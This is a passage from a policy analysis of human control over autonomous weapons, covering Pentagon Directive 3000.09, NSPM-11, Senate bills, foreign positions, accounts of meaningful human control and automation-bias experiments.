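The directive sets no pass mark for any of this. Its glossary explains that minimizing failure means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and not avoiding all risk by never attacking. A figure would help, because tests prove less than people tend to expect. Suppose testers show the software 300 civilian lorries and it never mistakes one for a military truck. They can then be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about

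3/300 = 1 in 100.

At that rate, a commander whose drones encounter 500 civilian lorries, as in the earlier example, could still expect 5 false targets. To lower that figure to one, the system would have to get through a test of about 1,500 lorries without a mistake, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

The services must also certify that operators have trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that they can exercise the appropriate judgment. They must review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do when an enemy interferes with it. The directive does not require operators to pass an examination.

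The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, which grew out of earlier ethical principles.

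Ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, and some projects were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

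At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they verify that the controls, procedures and training demonstrably allow that judgment, and that lawyers have completed a review of the weapon. A weapon in operational use counts as fielded even if its developers call it a prototype. The officials must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved.

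Some weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, provided they select only objects and not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that select only objects while defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

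The Phalanx gun is exempt from senior review when it fires at missiles. An American version of the South Korean sentry robot, with an automatic mode for shooting people, would need both senior reviews. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for design, testing and training. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

Many weapons that shoot down drones will fall under these exemptions because a drone is an object. This makes the ordinary safety and legal reviews more important. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened those reviews for counter-drone weapons in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system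 and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, so approving one is easier. The Pentagon said that the memorandum did not change the rules on operational use. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need" if any one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive puts no time limit on the waiver. The weapon would still have to meet the design standard, but the three officials would not have verified that it did.

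### Why "appropriate" judgment does not mean a human in the loop

The 20 drones that search for military trucks across 400 square kilometres are autonomous weapons under the directive, because "military trucks" is a general class of target. If the senior officials approved the design, a commander could launch the drones without anyone approving any individual truck as a target. Human judgment would consist of choosing the area, duration and type of target, and deciding that the software was reliable enough for those roads on that day.

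The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve every target, because it provides for the review of autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without a further decision by an operator. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, said on the day of the revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

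In 2026 a Defense Department official described the directive differently, saying the department maintains in it that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such statement, and its glossary defines weapons that need no operator after activation. The official may have meant that some person always decides to use the weapon, but by that definition a soldier who buries a landmine is also in the loop when someone steps on it a year later.

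Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, take the standard to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the weapon when necessary. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive applies to weapons that contain AI, support this reading by calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the directive's only requirement for a design that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs is in its definition of supervised weapons. Even under the more demanding reading, the human is on the loop rather than in it.

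### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets no standard of human judgment for the new version. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervised weapon that attacks by itself could meet that definition. The memorandum also directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the senior review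 could well count as one.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new directive had become public, so the 2023 text was still the latest known version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision on time without announcing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians, and that a host country might respond by restricting American bases or flights. An adversary would then have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this, and whether its protections would extend to targets recommended by decision-support software. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about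 the revision because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys.

Commanders have a real incentive to seek reliable weapons, since no commander wants a drone that may attack its own side. This incentive protects civilians less well, because a drone that hits every truck it sees, including trucks carrying flour, might still look reliable to a commander who mainly wants the enemy's trucks destroyed.

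The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a command to lead its use of such weapons. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memorandum of 30 November aims for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The memorandum adds that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

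### The targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's promise

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures the American armed forces use to decide what to attack. It did not disclose this publicly, but Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in June, in a report that NDTV republished. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, current practice has a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", but will shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

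A Pentagon official asked about the doctrine said that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

Strictly speaking, the official's statement and the doctrine can both be true. The official was talking about the present, and the doctrine also describes present practice as in-the-loop control. "Initiates actions" could refer to harmless steps, such as sending a surveillance drone to look again at a building. But the phrase would also cover firing a missile, and a person who monitors an attack that a machine started is on the loop rather than in it.

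The promise is also limited to "critical operational decisions", and the official did not explain which decisions are critical. The claim that the department's AI does not select or strike targets is more specific and has some support. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) within an autonomous weapon. However, the Phalanx has selected and struck targets by itself for decades, so the claim holds only if the Phalanx does not count as AI.

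The doctrine also warns that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use, and that the military must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI would require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. Outsiders can hardly judge how much influence these passages have, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

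### What the Senate bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to spell out the standard in law. It finished its draft of the annual defence policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, on 10 June 2026. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a weapon must have:

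- Operators must be able to supervise it and to intervene or end its operation.
- It must have a fail-safe that enables manual control.
- It must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The first of these would make on-the-loop control the normal minimum, so no one would have to approve each target. The directive sets no such minimum. The duty to keep records matters most to anyone who later investigates an attack. The directive provides for collecting data after fielding, mainly to support further testing, but does not explicitly require a record of why a weapon selected a particular target. The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

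The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure the weapons work as expected. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's text largely follows a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it divides into two levels. A level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. These levels rank weapons by danger but do not settle what the operator of a dangerous one has to do. NOTUS likewise found that the Senate text fell short of explaining what the human judgment would look like.

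The Coons–Reed bill is stricter than the directive in some ways. An approval would expire after three years, while under the directive it stands until the weapon or its use changes substantially. The Pentagon would also have to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently after deploying them.

In other ways the bill is looser than the directive. Its monitoring, testing and review requirements would not cover supervised weapons that engage only objects to intercept sudden or massed attacks, whereas the directive exempts these weapons only from the senior review. The bill would also allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified the congressional defence committees, and none of them objected within 30 days. This exception is sensible because a tired supervisor may stop the wrong engagement,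 but the department that wants to use the weapon would make the finding.

The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive while considering many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department.

Neither version was law by mid-November. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the act still had to be negotiated and passed, and that its future was uncertain because Democrats were about to take over both chambers. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act together with defence spending. The definition of human judgment may therefore depend on a budget dispute. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in January 2027, the text lapses and the new Congress has to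 start again.

### The nuclear exception

Unlike Directive 3000.09, American policy on nuclear weapons explicitly promises to keep a human in the loop. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to doing so in all cases, for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

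The wording covers the actions that inform the president as well as the launch itself. For instance, a warning system could not report an incoming attack without a person involved. The military can accept such a rule more readily for nuclear weapons than for a warship under missile attack, because it makes very few nuclear decisions and each could kill millions.

The posture review is Biden administration policy, which a later president can replace. The Senate committee would put part of the promise into law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Under the committee's text, a president could make the decision personally but base it on a target list that an AI program drew up.

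### Britain, Russia, China and Israel

The British Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It said this involvement could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits people set beforehand on how the weapon operates. The second option lets the weapon operate without a human in the loop after launch. British policy is therefore closer to the American standard than its wording suggests, although it declares some weapons unacceptable.

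A House of Lords committee urged the British government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. One hint of a change in 2026 comes from a Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, which mentions in passing that Britain might let AI choose targets, citing the Financial Times. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the policy has changed.

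Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. In earlier papers for the Geneva talks, it proposed that either a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or shut it down. If the higher-level system is a machine, a weapon could meet the Russian standard without a person monitoring it.

China has called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In its working papers for the Geneva talks, such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army would want to buy. A weapon with an off switch would be exempt, as would the Harpy, which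 does not learn in flight.

China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter than American policy. The weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this excludes a drone that keeps flying after losing its radio link, which American policy may allow. Many real weapons would then fit neither China's "acceptable" category nor its "unacceptable" one, and China has not made clear what rule applies to them.

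Israel has told the Geneva group that human judgment will always be an integral part of any process involving autonomous weapons. That could be true of almost any weapon, because people design, buy and launch all of them. The Israeli military was more specific in 2024 about the software it uses to find targets. It said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions. On paper, this requires more of the person who approves a target than Directive 3000.09 does, because the analyst has to check the machine's proposal against other information. But the Israeli military both writes these directives and judges whether analysts follow them.

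### Who must do what, and who checks

| Who | Duty | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American armed services | Design the weapon for appropriate human judgment, test it and review its legality | Before fielding, with new tests after changes | The Pentagon's test office and lawyers |
| American armed services | Certify that operators have trained | No fixed date, but training must be ready before fielding | The three senior reviewers, unless the weapon is exempt |
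| Three senior Pentagon officials | Approve autonomous weapons that are not exempt | Before formal development and before fielding | No outside body, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review |
| American commanders | Use the weapon lawfully and within its approval | In every operation | The chain of command |
| American operators | Use the weapon with care and within the law, with no general duty to approve each target | In every attack | The chain of command |
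| American nuclear forces | Keep a human in the loop | For every action critical to the president's decision | The president and the chain of command |
| British Ministry of Defence | Ensure context-appropriate human involvement | Through live supervision or limits set beforehand | The ministry, with scrutiny by Parliament |
| Russia | Keep control in a form it chooses | When it chooses | Russia itself |
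| China | Keep acceptable weapons under human control and able to be suspended | At any time during use | China itself |
| Israeli analysts | Examine each proposed target independently | Before its approval | The Israeli military |

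## What makes an approval a decision

A person can approve an attack without deciding anything. The British organisation Article 36, which works to limit the harm weapons do, gives an example in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) of someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person counts as a human in the loop because the weapon won't fire unless they press the button. But if the light were wired directly to the trigger, the weapon would hit the same targets.

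The standard of meaningful human control requires people to have substantial, not merely formal, control over an attack. The main accounts agree that the person at the button lacks such control, but they disagree about who must have it and at what point in an attack.

### The main accounts

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in response to the British government's promise to Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence said that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, provided the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that setting a weapon's mission parameters is not enough, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need information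 about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter because IHL attaches its duties to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing many of the rules on targeting, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the organisation Article 36 (2016) argues that only humans can do this. One attack may cover several objects, such as a formation of tanks. Article 36 fears that armies using weapons that search widely and for a long time will be tempted to call ever larger operations a single attack, as with the 20 drones released on one legal judgment. It sets no maximum size for an attack,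 but argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control because the commander can foresee less.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons armies already use. The two rejected a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which would have required "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Soldiers have fought without the former since at least the catapult, they wrote, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own version has three parts:

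- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have trained on it.

By this standard, the guns that defend ships against missiles are under meaningful control, although nobody approves each shot. People set the rules for using the guns, switch them on and can switch them off. This approach keeps the standard realistic but assumes accepted practice already involves meaningful control, so a careless practice could pass just because many armies follow it.

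Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, took a more abstract approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on theories of free will, which concern when people are responsible for what they do. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and the attack would have to change accordingly. If there were no children, it should not report any. Being right most of the time is not enough. The philosophers cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by checking for snow in the background, and would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An assessor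 can test for tracking by changing one fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the attack changes too, which it would not in the case of the lamp and the button.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software, then no one meets both requirements. In that case nobody is in control, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

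On this account, an autonomous weapon could remain under meaningful control even if no operator is watching it. Control does not make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage is in control of an unlawful attack.

SIPRI (2020), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute and the ICRC, divides control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings and human supervision. Limits on the surroundings get the least attention elsewhere, but they can greatly reduce mistakes. If the commander of the truck-hunting drones could close most of the roads to civilians, so that 50 lorries passed instead of 500, the expected number of false targets would fall from 5 to 0.5, even without human supervision.

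### The charge of vagueness

Critics say that the term "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, certain functions or each attack. Horowitz and Scharre warned that the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to settle the matter. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". A government could accept such a standard and still have people pull a trigger whenever a light comes on, without making any decision themselves.

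Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments agreed what human control consists of, and that "meaningful" signals that they still have to do so. This is a fair defence of the word, but Article 36 thereby concedes that the phrase alone cannot decide a case. IHL also contains vague words, such as its ban on "excessive" civilian harm, which gives no figure, but lawyers and armies have argued over "excessive" for decades and have many real attacks to compare.

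Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* treats "meaningful human control" as a placeholder that needs more precise content. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* objects that one specific requirement, the demand for information, adds nothing because the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather it. The demand may add no legal duty, but an assessor still needs to know what to ask for.

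### Five conditions for an assessor

Together, these accounts give five conditions that an assessor can check, though no single account lists all five. The person who approves an attack must have enough time, relevant information, an understanding of the system's limits and real authority to refuse, and must be answerable afterwards.

An article on The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, offers a good case for testing them. At 2.47 am, a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI system to strike one of seven targets on a list. The system gives a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds, 30 of which go to the legal officer.

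How much time is enough depends on what the person still has to decide. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an enemy aircraft, and Horowitz and Scharre still count that as control, because the pilot already knows the weapon and the situation. The Australian commander has never met the people who spent 16 hours building the file on the target. Suppose reading it takes 40 seconds, questioning the ally's intelligence cell takes 50, and the legal advice takes its 30. Done one after the other, these steps need

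40 + 50 + 30 = 120 seconds,

which is 30 more than the commander has. The time condition fails when the necessary checks don't fit into the time available, even if the strike turns out well. In the story it does turn out well, and the article puts that down to luck. Among the questions it suggests for the legal officer is a simple probe: "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" If the answer is something basic, such as who else is in the building, there was too little time.

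An approval fails the information condition when the person saw only the machine's conclusion and nothing that could have exposed a mistake. Coordinates and a score would not be enough, but drone footage might be if it showed the building recently enough and the person knew what to look for. The Cove article's legal officer would ask whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". That test is hard to meet because a second report may rest on the same intercepted call as the first.

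Understanding the system's limits means knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Article 36 described artillery shells that search a small area for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and could mistake a school bus for one. An officer who knows this can keep the shells away from roads with civilian traffic. A confidence score needs similar care. Suppose a score of 0.94 means that 94 in 100 such identifications are correct. If all seven targets on the list have that score and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is

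1 − 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three. This condition fails if the commander takes 0.94 for near certainty, or cannot say what the score measures. The software may be confident that it has found the right man and have no estimate of how many children live with him.

The main accounts give little separate attention to real authority to refuse, though an approval is hardly a decision if the officer is not allowed to refuse. The Cove article ends by reminding officers that they can say no. An assessor should find out what happens when officers refuse. The condition fails if a refusal needs a superior's consent and an approval does not, if refusing damages a career, or if the system passes a rejected target to other officers until one accepts it. People also tend to defer to machines, so an officer may have this authority and never use it.

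Answerability fails most obviously when no one can name the person who approved the attack. It also fails when the named person had no chance to know better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that blaming someone who lacked knowledge and opportunity is unfair and may not be upheld in court. An army therefore cannot meet this condition by appointing someone to take the blame. Answerability is also meant to influence people before a strike, because those who expect to explain it have a reason to check it.

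### A pilot drops a bomb on coordinates that others chose

Ekelhof describes a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work in targeting. An F-16 is to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a weapons recommendation, the intended point of impact and the weather forecast.

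The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound. The computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

There was enough time to decide, because the staff planned the strike in advance and the pilot could raise doubts during the briefing and the flight. The pilot also has much better information than a lamp would give, but it comes as other people's conclusions and the pilot cannot update it. If a bus has stopped outside the gate since the staff last looked, the pilot will not know. The staff meet the information condition only for the moment when they checked.

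A trained pilot will understand the bomb's main limit, which is that it flies to its coordinates whatever is there. If someone has swapped two digits, it will hit the wrong building. Ekelhof explains that a pilot on such a mission may often strike without asking for further approval when the risk to civilians is low. Her account does not make clear whether the pilot could also bring the bomb home without penalty, so an assessor would have to ask. The pilot answers for releasing the right bomb at the right place, the analysts for the file, and the commander for ordering the strike.

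Taken alone, then, the pilot's press of the switch is a decision to carry out an order. The decision to destroy this compound was made elsewhere, and the accounts differ on where.

| Account | Where the decision to hit the compound lies | What would leave the strike without one |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | With the person who judged this particular attack, most likely the commander | Nobody judged this attack on its own facts |
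| Horowitz and Scharre | Divided, with the staff and commander answering for the target and the pilot for the release | Each relied blindly on the others |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | With anyone in the chain of design and use who understood the system and their own responsibility | No such person existed, or no new fact could have changed the strike |
| SIPRI and the ICRC | In the limits on the bomb and its surroundings, and in supervision up to the release | The limits and the supervision were both missing |
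| Ekelhof | Spread over the whole targeting process | The military as an organisation did not control its critical choices |

If software had instead picked the compound, and an officer had approved it with a single keypress as part of a list of sixty, the pilot would still get the same kind of file, fly the same route and press the same switch. But nobody would have made the decision the pilot was relying on.

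### At the trigger or across the whole process

Ekelhof concludes from her example that most proposals are wrong to focus on the operator and the weapon at the moment of use, because armies spread the important choices over many people and stages. She would instead ask how the military as an organisation keeps control, and she warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

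The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and others think a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, whereas the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under control if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch it. The two philosophers agree with Roorda in principle, since a person can control an event from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that today's procedures suffice. A general would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, its resistance to hacking and the training of its operators. A rule requiring these assessments does not give generals the ability to make them.

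Supporters of meaningful human control also deny that they ever meant only control over the trigger. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea, replies in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that it did not require physical control over the weapon and that it covers the processes and doctrine behind an attack. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation* adds that the operator enters the process late and can influence only what the designers have left open. Ekelhof would keep meaningful control as a threshold for acceptable conduct, as long as people apply it to the distributed process.

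Writers still disagree about whether the information behind an attack must come together in a single decision. In *Human control and autonomous weapons*, Article 36 accepts that control operates before, during and after an attack, but insists that it cover attacks at the most basic tactical level. Otherwise, a commander could find a large operation lawful as a whole even though it included individually unlawful strikes. The organisation also holds that information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings must "coalesce" somewhere, so that someone can make an informed judgment. Ekelhof doubts that military practice has any such ultimate decision.

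Article 36 has the stronger argument here, because judging proportionality means comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. If one analyst knows that twelve people live next to the compound, and an officer in another building knows that the enemy abandoned it last week, neither can make the comparison until one person knows both facts. That person need not be the pilot, and pilots couldn't follow a rule that required them to repeat the whole assessment in the cockpit. An assessor should therefore trace the chain of approvals back from the trigger to find a person who meets the conditions for this attack. If no one does, the approval doesn't count as a decision, however many people signed it.

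### Judgment or control

The United States prefers the word "judgment", which also appears in NATO's principles for military AI, in the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". According to the Lieber Institute, the United States is concerned that too much emphasis on technical control over machines can obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators.

The word "judgment" fits much of the law. Telling a soldier from a civilian and weighing harm against advantage are judgments, and a person can make them well or badly with any weapon. The word also fits a pilot dropping a bomb, since the attack can still be lawful even though the pilot has no control over the bomb after releasing it.

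But a judgment has no effect unless someone can act on it. Article 36 infers from rules such as the duty to call off a mistaken attack that the law requires some form of control as well as judgment. The United States would answer that the duty covers only what is feasible, and that no one can recall a bomb once it has been dropped.

How much this matters depends on how long the weapon acts after the last human judgment. A bomb released at nine kilometres falls for about √(2 × 9,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 43 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and little will usually change at the compound in that time. A loitering munition may search for three hours, about 250 times as long, during which a convoy can leave, a market can open and a unit can surrender. A commander who judged carefully at launch has met the requirement for "judgment", but by the third hour the weapon is acting on a description of the place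 that may no longer be accurate. Article 36 therefore asks for a means of timely intervention in weapons that operate for longer periods, but not in every bomb.

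## Testing whether operators can overrule the machine

An officer may have the time, information and authority to refuse a machine's recommendation and still approve one that is wrong. To find out how often this will happen, testers have to show wrong recommendations to the people who will use the weapon, before the army fields it, and count how many they approve.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. In an omission error, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, the software may correctly identify a troop carrier but miss the ambulance parked beside it, and the officer may not think to look for one. A test that used only wrong recommendations would not detect omission errors.

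People also reject sound advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would never make a commission error, so testers also have to count how often a reviewer rejects sound advice.

### What a review removes

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A reviewer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the right ones.

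| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Approved | 882 | 70 | 952 |

The share of wrong targets among those approved is

70/952 ≈ 7.4 per cent,

against 10 per cent without review. The reviewer has prevented 30 wrong attacks at the cost of 18 valid targets, which is probably worth doing. But seven out of ten errors got through, and a minister who told the public that a human checks every target would be unlikely to mention that.

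The approval rate of 95 per cent is a poor measure of the quality of the review. A reviewer who rejected 48 recommendations at random would have the same approval rate, and about 10 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong. Review lowers that share only if the reviewer rejects a larger proportion of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones. Measuring both proportions requires knowing which recommendations are wrong. Finding out may take months in a war, but the organisers of a test know because they wrote the wrong ones.

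The number of wrong attacks can also rise when the share of errors falls. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) notes that decision-support systems let armies generate and attack more targets, and do so faster. If the same staff would have produced 200 targets without the program, 10 per cent of them wrong, they would have attacked 20 wrong targets, compared with 70 with the program and the reviewer.

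### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

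Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

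These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so an army cannot replace a test with a questionnaire about how much its operators trust the software.

The aid did improve the average result. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An army that looked only at the average would field the aid without knowing that its crews now missed two in five of the rare events the aid failed to detect, which in targeting could include the presence of an ambulance.

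### A missile aid that its designers cut back

Testing is most useful while designers can still change the system. The US Navy wanted operators to be able to redirect a new cruise missile, the Tactical Tomahawk, in flight, with up to 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of the operators' display on 64 engineering students, who had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz before the test.

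The students had to choose a missile to send to a newly discovered target. In one trial, the chart showed which missiles could reach the target and how much time remained to redirect each one. In the other, the chart also ranked the three candidate missiles. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer's algorithm could not use a piece of intelligence the students had.

The ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Those who saw a wrong ranking gave more wrong answers than those who saw a correct one. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in 40 experiments (p = 0.024). However, the intelligence may also have made the problem harder for the students who saw a wrong ranking, and Cummings and Guerlain concede that the result does not establish cause and effect.

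They removed the ranking anyway. In the next prototype, the computer would still search for every missile that could reach the target, a task that would overwhelm a person, but it would recommend none of them and leave the choice to the operator. They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show people the situation and not tell them what to do. A targeting program built on that principle would show the officer the footage and the intercepted calls without ranking the buildings.

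### How far the results apply to soldiers

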